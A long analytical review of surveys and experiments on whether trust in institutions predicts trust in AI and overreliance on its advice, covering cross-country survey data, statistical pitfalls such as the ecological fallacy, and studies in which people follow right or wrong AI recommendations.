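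The researchers then tried to predict which students would choose AI in three situations where it was the most popular choice. In all three, students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. But the models predicted poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a standard measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They correctly predicted the choices of 61% to 71% of students. Judging by the published figures, roughly 80% chose AI in these situations, so guessing "AI" for everyone would have been more accurate.

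The design also makes this result more likely because students could choose only one guide. Those who ruled out priests and adults had to choose something else, even if they trusted AI no more than their classmates did. The questions were about people rather than public bodies. A student may distrust the adults they know and still trust the health ministry, so the study does not test whether distrust of institutions leads people to AI.

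*The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026), a larger survey, measured both kinds of trust in 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland in March 2025. Those who trusted AI providers and their regulators more also trusted AI more, while those who trusted people in general more trusted AI slightly less. Taken at face value, this means that trust can transfer from institutions to AI while AI also substitutes for people. The evidence on trust in people is mixed, though, because people in Japan and the UK who trusted others more also trusted AI more.

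### Chatbots ranked above politicians

The Global Dialogues are a series of international surveys about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds from 2025, with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries. Respondents trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, civil servants and faith leaders, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. Thirty-seven percent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

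In Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. This ranking does not show whether the people who distrust their representatives are the ones who trust chatbots, so it cannot establish that people are replacing institutions with AI. The following table shows two hypothetical groups of 100 people that both match these percentages.

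| | Trust chatbots, among the 28 who trust officials | Trust chatbots, among the 72 who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 24 (86%) | 34 (47%) |
| Substitution | 10 (36%) | 48 (67%) |

In both groups, 58 people trust chatbots and 28 trust officials. In the transfer group, people who trust officials are more likely to trust chatbots, and in the substitution group they are less likely to. The overall percentages are the same in both groups, so they can't be used to tell the groups apart.

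The figures of 58% trusting chatbots and 28% trusting elected officials also do not show how many people trust chatbots more than officials. The share who trust chatbots but not officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusts both. The Collective Intelligence Project states that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, but that is a different claim from the two separate figures.

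The Japanese survey found that people who trusted the government more also trusted AI more, even though respondents overall trusted AI very slightly more than the government (3.41 against 3.36). In the UK, respondents trusted the government more than AI (2.85 against 2.48), the opposite of the order in the Global Dialogues. The wording of the questions may partly explain this difference. Pickering and colleagues asked about "artificial intelligence" in general, while the Global Dialogues question was whether chatbots act in people's best interests, which may have made respondents think of a tool they had chosen and found useful.

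The Global Dialogues data are public, so researchers could check whether the same people trust both chatbots and officials. They would still have trouble separating differences between people from differences between countries. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, each round had about 1,000 participants. With around 70 countries, that averages about 14 people per country.

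### General trustingness and habits of answering

Surveys could find a link between institutional trust and trust in AI even if neither affects the other. Some people trust almost everything more than others do, and some tend to choose high numbers or agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose Anna and Ben feel the same about the government and about AI, but Anna tends to choose higher numbers. She gives the government 5 and AI 4, while Ben gives them 3 and 2. With enough respondents like these, trust in the government would appear to predict trust in AI.

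Even a weak habit can have this effect. If it accounts for 15% of the variation in the answers to each of two otherwise unrelated questions, those answers will have a correlation of 0.15. The link Pickering and colleagues found is about that size. One standard deviation more trust in the government went with roughly 0.13 standard deviations more trust in AI in Japan and 0.14 in the UK.

Their estimates compare people who gave the same answers about scientists and other people, which should remove part of any such habit, but probably not all of it, because a few questions measure only roughly how trusting someone is. In the UK, the figures for the government, scientists and other people are too close to tell apart, as they might be if all three reflected the same general tendency. In Japan, trust in scientists predicted trust in AI about twice as strongly as trust in the government or in other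 people did, which a general tendency alone would not explain.

Huang and colleagues and Bullock and colleagues both checked for shared answering habits with Harman's test, which measures how much of the variation in all the answers a single factor can explain. That factor explained 32% in China and 37% in the United States. Both teams found this reassuring because it was below their cutoff, 40% for one team and 50% for the other. But a habit that explained 15% of the variation would pass either cutoff, so the test cannot rule out a habit large enough to matter here. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not definitive.

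The Swiss survey allows a better check because it included both favourable and unfavourable statements about AI. People with more trust in others scored lower on both trust in AI and distrust of AI, which surprised the researchers. A habit of agreeing with statements could explain both results. The scale for trust in people included distrustful statements such as "You can't trust strangers anymore", so people who agree with most statements would seem to distrust others. They would also agree both that AI is trustworthy and that it can intentionally do bad things. The apparent evidence that people who distrust others turn to AI may therefore come partly from the survey's wording.

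The same habit of agreeing with statements cannot fully explain the result for providers and regulators. People who trusted them more agreed more with favourable statements about AI and less with unfavourable ones, whereas the habit would have raised agreement with both. This is the best sign in these surveys that the positive link is real. However, the questions were about bodies that make or regulate AI, so the result may not hold for trust in a benefits agency or a court.

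### Cause, behaviour and misplaced trust

Even a real link would not show that institutional trust causes trust in AI. Supporters of a governing party that promotes AI may trust both the government and AI for political reasons, and good experiences with a government chatbot may increase people's trust in the government. Pickering and colleagues say they found associations and cannot claim causation. Experiments are better for finding causes, and researchers in Estonia and China have run some with government chatbots.

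The surveys also did not observe anyone using AI advice. Michel and Siegrist came closest by asking people in Switzerland how far AI should be involved in 17 tasks, from searching for information to delivering court judgments. People with more trust in providers and regulators wanted AI to be more involved, but only because they also trusted AI itself more.

If institutional trust affects reliance in the same indirect way, its effect is probably very small. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.26 between trust in an AI system and use of its explanations. Multiplying this by the 0.14 found in the UK gives about 0.04. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people and measures, and institutional trust could also affect reliance in other ways. A study would need about 6,000 participants to have a good chance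 of detecting a correlation that small.

Finally, the surveys cannot show whether anyone trusts AI too much or too little, because respondents rated it without seeing any of its answers. For example, a rating of 6 out of 7 would be too high for a benefits chatbot that is wrong half the time.

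## Comparisons between countries

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, within a country, people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about the AI it uses, but countries with more trusting populations are not consistently more optimistic. Both findings come from the 2025 survey that the OECD also used to measure trust. A government therefore cannot use its country's level of trust to predict how people will receive its AI.

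### What people expect from government AI

The OECD asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve six outcomes. It counted answers of 6 to 10 as confident.

| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
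| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average across member countries, 35% of people were confident of none of these outcomes, 25% of one or two, 19% of three or four, and 22% of five or six. The 35% includes some people who were not pessimists, because anyone who gave the neutral answer, 5, to all six questions would be counted in it. For some outcomes, a quarter of respondents were neutral or did not know. Only 40% thought they understood AI well enough to explain it to others.

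The share of people confident of none is above 40% in Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, the Slovak Republic and the United Kingdom, and in Bulgaria, a candidate for OECD membership. Of these countries, Norway and Iceland usually rank high in surveys of institutional trust, while Latvia and the Slovak Republic usually rank low. Noticeably more people had positive expectations in Korea and Switzerland. The OECD mentions experience with digital public services and cultural attitudes to technology as possible reasons.

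The OECD also used a regression to predict how many of the six outcomes each person was confident of, comparing people within the same country. A regression estimates how much one characteristic matters when the others stay the same.

| Comparison | Extra outcomes (of six) |
|---|---|
| Expects the government to regulate new technologies well | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others, rather than not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
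| Expects the government to balance the interests of different generations | 0.40 |
| Expects the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Expects the government to cooperate with others on long-term issues | 0.38 |
| Aged 18 to 29, rather than 50 or over | 0.35 |
| Expects agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |
| Man, rather than woman | 0.21 |

People who trusted the national government or the civil service were also confident of more outcomes, but the difference was smaller than it was for people who were confident in regulation or in the handling of long-term issues.

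Confidence in regulation has the strongest link to overreliance, but the survey question that measured it gave AI as an example of a new technology. That wording may inflate the link, as it may in the American and Chinese surveys that mentioned AI when asking about institutions.

The model probably understates the importance of general trust in government. If people trust the government because they think it regulates well and handles data carefully, controlling for those opinions also controls for much of their trust.

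Confidence in regulation also seems to fit the differences between countries better than trust does. Across the OECD, 42% of people expect their government to regulate new technologies well, compared with 60% in Switzerland, 54% in Korea, 33% in Estonia, 30% in Ireland, 28% in the Slovak Republic and 26% in Latvia. But six countries from the two ends of the range are too few to establish a pattern.

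### How a link among people can disappear among countries

The OECD's two findings can both be true. The following table uses invented figures for two countries. In both, people who trust the government are 20 percentage points more likely to be optimistic about its AI than people who do not.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the government | 60% | 30% |
| Optimistic, among those who trust it | 40% | 60% |
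| Optimistic, among the rest | 20% | 40% |
| Optimistic overall | 32% | 46% |

Country A has twice as many trusting people, but it is less optimistic overall. To see why, let t be the share of people who trust the government, u the share of the others who are optimistic, and d the gap in optimism between the two groups. Then:

optimism overall = u + d × t

This gives 20 + 20 × 0.6 = 32% for country A and 40 + 20 × 0.3 = 46% for country B. Country A's higher trust adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 points to its figure, but other differences between the countries add 20 points to country B's, so country B is 14 points higher.

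Under the same formula, if trusting people were only 10 points more likely to be optimistic, country A's large lead in trust would add only 3 points to its share of optimists. Surveys of individuals find only a weak link between trust in government and trust in AI, so other differences between countries can easily outweigh differences in trust.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from group averages. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. People with higher incomes were more likely to trust AI, but trust was lower in advanced economies, most of which are richer, than in emerging ones. Someone who had only the country averages might have made this mistake and concluded that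 having more money makes people distrust AI.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% across these countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% did not. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%. About two-thirds or more trusted their country in Indonesia, Israel, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea.

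In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The gap in Greece was 35 percentage points. But average trust in AI is higher in Greece than in some countries with more faith in their regulators. Gillespie and colleagues measured it at 4.1 out of 7 in Greece, compared with 3.5 in Germany and 3.6 in Australia and the Netherlands.

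Answers to Pew's question also partly reflect politics, since in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. A change of government could therefore change who trusts AI regulation even if the regulation stayed the same.

### Emerging economies

The largest differences in attitudes to AI are between advanced and emerging economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them. In the table, "confident" means at least moderately confident that an organisation will develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

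| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had training in AI | 32% | 50% |
| Confident in their government | 58% | 65% |
| Confident in big technology companies | 64% | 84% |

Confidence in government does not differ enough to explain the 18-point gap in trust in AI. Even if people who are confident in their government were 40 points more likely to trust AI, which would be a very strong link, the 7-point difference in confidence would account for only about 3 of the 18 points by the formula above. Confidence in technology companies differs almost three times as much, so people in emerging economies may trust the makers of AI more without trusting the state much more.

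The samples may exaggerate the gap. In emerging economies, people who answer online surveys tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. 87% of the Indian respondents had a university degree, compared with 31% of the Germans. Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for age and education, but these controls cannot show what people who never answer online surveys think.

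*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a working paper, combined the same survey data with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in countries with lower democracy scores accepted AI more, trusted it more and thought it more trustworthy. On its own, the index accounted for about half of the variation between countries in each of these attitudes. Including the index in the analysis also reduced the gap in acceptance and trust between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%.

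Without controls, average trust in AI is about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point scale in a country that scores five points higher on democracy. After controlling for national income, age, gender, education and knowledge of AI, the difference is about 0.2 points and no longer statistically significant. Democracy's links with acceptance and perceived trustworthiness remain significant. But a model with 11 predictors and only 47 countries cannot reliably separate the predictors' effects, especially because rich countries also tend to have older populations and be more democratic.

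Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who have lived with opaque government decisions get used to them, and so demand fewer explanations from AI. This would matter for overreliance because people who do not expect reasons are less likely to check them for mistakes. But the survey did not measure tolerance of opaque systems, so this explanation is a conjecture. The researchers ruled out one alternative, that the recent spread of AI had lowered democracy scores, by showing that scores from 2017 gave similar results.

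Democracy scores also don't measure institutional trust, because people can trust an undemocratic government or distrust a democratic one. Kiss and Rosa-García cite Pham and colleagues' survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries. Respondents in the less democratic countries trusted government bodies more and had a more positive attitude to AI, but they didn't trust particular AI applications more.

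### Trust in AI and in people in China and the United States

Substitution could also make AI more popular where institutions are worse. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, cite research in which people from more corrupt countries more strongly preferred algorithms over human decision-makers. Someone who expects an official to ask for a bribe has a good reason to prefer a machine, even if they have a low opinion of it.

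One survey covered 289 people in China and 288 in the United States, all aged 18 to 50. Participants rated how much they trusted various people and two kinds of AI: physical devices such as robots, and software such as chatbots. In both countries, participants trusted AI less than they trusted family and close friends, but more than they trusted strangers. Chinese participants trusted chatbots clearly more than ordinary friends and distant relatives, while Americans trusted chatbots about as much as those groups.

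In both countries, people who trusted others more also trusted AI more. The correlations were all positive, though some were as low as 0.15 in China and 0.17 in the United States. This goes against the idea that people turn to AI because they distrust other people. It does not contradict the research on corruption, because the quality of a country's officials could raise or lower everyone's trust in AI while more trusting people still trust it more than their compatriots do.

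The survey had no questions about trust in government, and some of its measures were weak. Participants answered only one question about each kind of AI. In the United States, answers about ordinary friends and distant relatives were only loosely related, so averaging them may not measure one kind of trust. The questions about people's general tendency to trust had an even lower reliability score there, 0.26, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. The American results on how trust develops are therefore much less certain than the ranking of AI, friends and strangers.

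### Other explanations for the differences between countries

Institutional trust is one of several possible explanations for the gap between emerging and advanced economies. Income is one of the strongest alternatives, perhaps because people with lower incomes often lack access to services. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more to people who have limited access to information and services. Someone without a doctor nearby may value a medical chatbot that a patient with a good clinic would ignore. That person could rely on the chatbot without any special trust in either the government or AI.

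Within the OECD, an ageing population could slightly lower a country's optimism about AI without lowering its trust in government. Of people aged 50 or over, 41% were confident of none of the six outcomes, compared with 24% of those aged 18 to 29. Trust in government varies little with age and is slightly higher among older people. If 20% of a country's adults were in the older group instead of the younger one, the share confident of none would rise by only 3.4 percentage points (0.2 × 17).

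Age and training in AI also do not separate the countries that are sceptical of government AI from the more positive ones. The table combines the OECD's results with figures from Gillespie and colleagues.

| Country | Expectations of government AI | Average age of adults surveyed | Had AI training | Trust in AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Sceptical | 48 | 42% | 4.4 |
| Estonia | Sceptical | 47 | 46% | 4.0 |
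| Latvia | Sceptical | 48 | 39% | 4.3 |
| Switzerland | More positive | 49 | 45% | 4.1 |
| Korea | More positive | 48 | 36% | 4.1 |

Trust in AI does not separate them either. Norway has the highest average trust in AI of any advanced economy, yet more than 40% of Norwegians are confident of none of the OECD's outcomes. Most Norwegians also told Gillespie and colleagues that they had at least moderate confidence in the government to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

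Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers counted answers. Gillespie and colleagues counted "moderate confidence", the middle of five options, as confidence, but the OECD did not count the middle of its scale that way. A Norwegian with middling views could therefore be counted as confident in one survey but not in the other.

Trust in AI also differs greatly between high-trust countries. In Finland, 79% of people expect public agencies to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, and 56% expect the government to regulate new technologies well, both far above average. Yet Finland's average trust in AI is 3.2, the lowest of the 47 countries. Taken alone, Norway would suggest that trust in government goes with trust in AI, but Finland would suggest the opposite.

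Familiarity with AI explains differences between people better than it explains differences between these countries. About 30% of people who could explain AI to others were confident of five or six outcomes, compared with about 10% of those who knew least about it. But understanding does not always increase trust. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,921 people in 20 countries. Those with better statistical literacy trusted algorithms less for high-stakes decisions, but more for low-stakes decisions when the algorithms were familiar.

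Media coverage is also a plausible explanation, but there is much less evidence for it. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues argue that the media's framing of AI can distort people's view of its risks. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that American films often portray robots as threats, while East Asian stories more often portray them as helpers or heroes. To test whether such differences matter, researchers would need to measure coverage in many countries and check whether trust changed after coverage did.

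In some countries, people may also be afraid to speak freely about the government. If they overstate their trust in it and praise a technology that it promotes, a survey could show high trust in both when people trust neither. This is unlikely to explain the OECD's results, since nearly all its members are democracies. It could affect the comparison of emerging and advanced economies, but Kiss and Rosa-García still found lower acceptance of AI in more democratic countries after they excluded China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

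More than half of the Chinese employees also admitted using AI at work in ways that broke their employer's rules. This is weak evidence that people answered political questions honestly, because admitting it in an anonymous survey is much safer than criticising the government. A list experiment could check whether they did. Researchers ask people only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody has to reveal an opinion about a particular one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, see an extra statement about the government, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it.

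### Using AI output at work without checking it

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees who use AI how often they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. Across all countries, 34% said never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The 66% that the study reports as having done this therefore includes the 24% who had done it only rarely.

Unchecked use appears to be more common in countries where people trust AI more. The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) report a rate of 78% in China, an emerging economy, and, in a separate summary, 51% in New Zealand. The CHRO Association, an American body for heads of human resources, reports 58% for the United States.

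| | China | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in AI (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 78% | 58% | 51% |
| Made mistakes at work because of AI | 73% | 57% | 46% |

Three countries cannot represent all emerging and advanced economies, and how often people use AI could explain much of the difference. If two equally careful employees each have a 2% chance of accepting any given answer unchecked, the one who asks 20 questions has a 33% chance of doing so at least once, while the one who asks 50 has a 64% chance. Employees in emerging economies use AI more, with 72% using it regularly at work compared with 49% in advanced economies.

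Unchecked use also differs from overreliance, because an employee who accepts a correct translation without checking it has saved time and lost nothing. The question about mistakes is more relevant because it covers errors that reached someone's work. But employees can report only the mistakes they noticed, so careful employees may report a larger share of their mistakes than careless ones.

Among employees in organisations that use AI, those who trusted it more at work were less likely to evaluate its output and consider its limits. Employees whose trust was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.24 standard deviations lower on this critical engagement. Trust in AI may therefore lead people to check its answers less, which would make them more likely to accept wrong ones.

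Trust in government probably has a much smaller effect. Multiplying 0.24 by 0.14, the link between trust in government and trust in AI in the UK, gives a rough estimate of 0.03 standard deviations less critical engagement.

The same model gives reasons to expect both more and less checking in emerging economies. People there trust AI more, which is associated with less critical engagement, but they also report knowing more about it, which is associated with considerably more critical engagement. Employees trained in AI were more likely than others to have used it in complacent or inappropriate ways (63% against 46%), but also more likely to engage critically with it most of the time (53% against 40%). These findings are compatible because the first includes people who had rarely used AI carelessly, while the second describes usual habits.

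A direct comparison of overreliance between countries needs an experiment, such as one that asked people in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of AI.

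## Experiments that test whether people follow right and wrong AI advice

In experiments, people accept a lot of wrong AI advice, and those who trust AI more tend to accept more of it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who trust their institutions more also accept more wrong advice. The largest experiment recruited adults in nine countries, including Sweden, China, Russia and the United States, but the researchers asked them about AI, not public bodies.

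### Controlling when the advice is wrong

In experiments where people can change their answer after seeing advice, researchers usually decide beforehand which advice will be wrong. They do this because real AI systems make many of their mistakes on questions that people also find hard. If people followed wrong advice on those questions, the cause could be either the advice or the difficulty. To separate the two, researchers can give some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same question.

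*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the rates were 34% and 20%. The gap is 14 percentage points in both cases, so by this measure people in the first study were more willing to switch but no better at telling good advice from bad.

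### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

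Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first practised five times without a time limit and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were hidden.

After each first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from a team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described this adviser as either having "extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. The source, the description and whether the advice was right varied at random. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

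Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is lower than the switch rate as defined here, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would have contradicted the participant in about half of those rounds. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

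Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how experience with AI affects reliance. They expected people with no experience to be wary of AI, people with a little to be overconfident about it, and people with a lot to know its limits. The table shows how often, according to their models, people would change their answer after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
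| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of using AI or programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall, because few people were at the top of these scales. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The models also fit a curve with a single bend, so their predictions for experts depend partly on the many people with little or average experience.

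These percentages combine good and bad switches. Horowitz and Kahn separated the two in an appendix on AI advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with a lot of background in AI were better at choosing when to follow its advice. Nearly 70% of their switches corrected a mistake, compared with about half among those with little background in AI.

The experiment doesn't clearly show that people followed AI more than humans. People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested. The preprint's main regression compares AI advice with everything else, including about 10,000 rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. It estimates that AI advice raised switching by 4.5 percentage points, but this comparison would have produced a gap of about 4.6 points even if people had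 followed humans and AI equally often.

The preprint is also inconsistent about whether people who like AI follow it more. Participants rated seven statements, such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister". According to the text, people with more positive attitudes relied more on AI advice, but in the regression table the coefficients for attitude are negative in all four models, and one is statistically significant at the 5% level. The models control for familiarity with AI, and people more familiar with AI tended to like it more, which might explain part of the difference. Until the two results are reconciled, the experiment is poor evidence for a link in either direction.

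### What the nine-country experiment leaves open

Horowitz and Kahn did not ask participants how much they trusted their government, courts or armed forces. Trust in the armed forces could have mattered, since participants played members of their country's military and the advice came from their own team. Someone who thinks the military tests its equipment carefully has reason to believe that an algorithm described as well tested is reliable.

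The researchers distinguished trust in AI from confidence in it, which was the closest they came to studying institutional trust. They describe confidence as faith in the people who program and test the AI and in the rules those people follow. To vary confidence, they described the algorithm giving advice as either well tested or still being tested. The well-tested algorithm persuaded considerably more of the participants with above-average trust in AI, but the description made little difference to the rest. An official assurance about an AI system may therefore have the most effect on people who already trust the technology.

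The analysis does not compare countries either. It gives each country its own average rate of switching and compares people within countries, which controls for any tendency of Swedes to follow advice more than Russians. The data could support a comparison of countries' rates of harmful switching. Each country's participants received wrong AI advice about 2,200 times, and it contradicted a right first answer in roughly half of those cases, which is enough to estimate a country's rate to within about three percentage points. But nine countries would be too few to separate institutional trust from income, age and other differences between them.

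The task also makes it hard to say that people relied on advice too much. In the practice rounds, participants were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, someone who always adopted the AI's answer would have lost only three percentage points of accuracy, since the AI was right half the time. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice.

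### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) avoided the last problem by analysing wrong advice only in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against a guide. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

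| | Cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Background in AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, simple count | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression estimates are about twice as high as the simple counts, mainly because they cover only rounds in which the AI advice was wrong. The simple counts seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The regression estimates are therefore the better measure of overreliance. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

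Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public were equally reluctant to accept right advice, rejecting it in 44% and 45% of rounds. But only about half of the rounds had right advice, so these figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of it. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. It is therefore unclear whether cadets' caution led them to miss good advice.

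The cadets resisted wrong advice even though they were more excited about AI than the public and saw more benefits in it. They were, however, less inclined to think it more accurate than people. In the regression, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Liking AI did not go with overrelying on it in this study, at least among young people with a university education.

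The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser was described as well tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it was and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates barely differed (11.7% and 11.4%). These rates come from the study's text. Its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, but cadets switched less than the public in both. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It was sensible given what the cadets knew, but it could not have made them more accurate, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets were taking someone's word that the adviser had been tested, and people who trust the military may be especially ready to do that.

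The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the cadets' training, which includes courses on working with AI. West Point selects its students, and they were much better at identifying aircraft before any advice appeared. The cadets were Americans, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also volunteers from a compulsory course who received a small amount of course credit, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey.

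The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem, although Kahn and colleagues argue that it matters little because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. ChatGPT became popular after the first survey, and many people have since seen a chatbot make things up, so young civilians tested in 2025 might also have been more careful. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to assign it at random, or at least test the same cadets before and after it.

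### Wrong advice that people had reason to reject

Many participants in the aircraft task had little knowledge of their own to rely on. An earlier experiment, reported in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), fits the definition of overreliance more closely. Participants made decisions with money at stake in an uncertain situation that they had some information about. They often followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted both that information and their own assessment. This cost them money and harmed other participants.

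Klingbeil and colleagues conclude that merely knowing that advice comes from an AI makes people overrely on it. The aircraft experiment suggests that this conclusion is too general, since a well-tested human analyst persuaded people more often than a well-tested algorithm did.

Wrong AI answers can hurt people's performance on reasoning problems. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people an AI assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions suggest an obvious answer that is wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants could choose whether to consult the assistant, and they did more than half the time.

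PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports the results of the first experiment. People without the AI assistant got about 46% of the problems right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the assistant was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Participants had not given an answer first, so these are not switch rates. Those who opened the chat may also have been the ones who were stuck.

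By these figures, the assistant added 25 percentage points when it was right and took away 15 when it was wrong. If p is the share of problems on which it is right, the average effect on accuracy is:

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

This is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. People could therefore accept four out of five wrong answers and still gain from the assistant if it was right on at least four problems in ten. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more deferred to it more, as did people who got less enjoyment from thinking and those who scored lower on a reasoning test. Paying people for right answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the harm from the assistant's wrong answers.

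Feedback may help more when people use the same adviser repeatedly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed a series of questions with an AI. Participants who learned the correct answer after each question adjusted to how helpful the AI had been. Those who did not were as easily persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. This supports the idea that specific learning requires feedback, which benefit claimants like Anna seldom get.

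People may also accept wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with trust. Most experiments make participants choose an answer, even though admitting ignorance is sometimes the best response. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with questions that the AI almost always got wrong. People who saw its advice were less willing to say they did not know, even when they were paid for accuracy. They may have trusted the AI, but having an answer at hand may also have made committing to one seem less risky, or the fluent wording may have hidden the warning signs that usually make people pause. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and only the first gives institutional trust an obvious role.

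### Trust in the system and the decision to check

Two experiments from 2026 looked at trust, checking and wrong advice together. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each judged eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker that was wrong about half of them. They could use the AI's verdict on a claim or decide that the claim needed more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

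These participants could check the verdicts unusually easily. Two documents containing the evidence were on the same screen as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. That may be why they rejected most of the wrong verdicts. But the right and wrong verdicts concerned different claims, so the wrong ones may also have been easier to doubt.

The more people trusted the fact-checker, the more often they followed its verdicts. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. This correlation covers right and wrong verdicts together, so it does not show overreliance. Warren and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.26, between trust and how often people used the AI's explanations.

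The results also contain an unexplained contradiction. The overall correlation between trust and following the AI is positive (0.425), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups of participants, which saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This pattern is possible only if the groups differ greatly, and these groups used similar shares of the verdicts (52%, 58% and 54%) and did not differ noticeably in trust. One set of figures must therefore contain an error or use a reversed scale, so the 0.425 needs confirmation.

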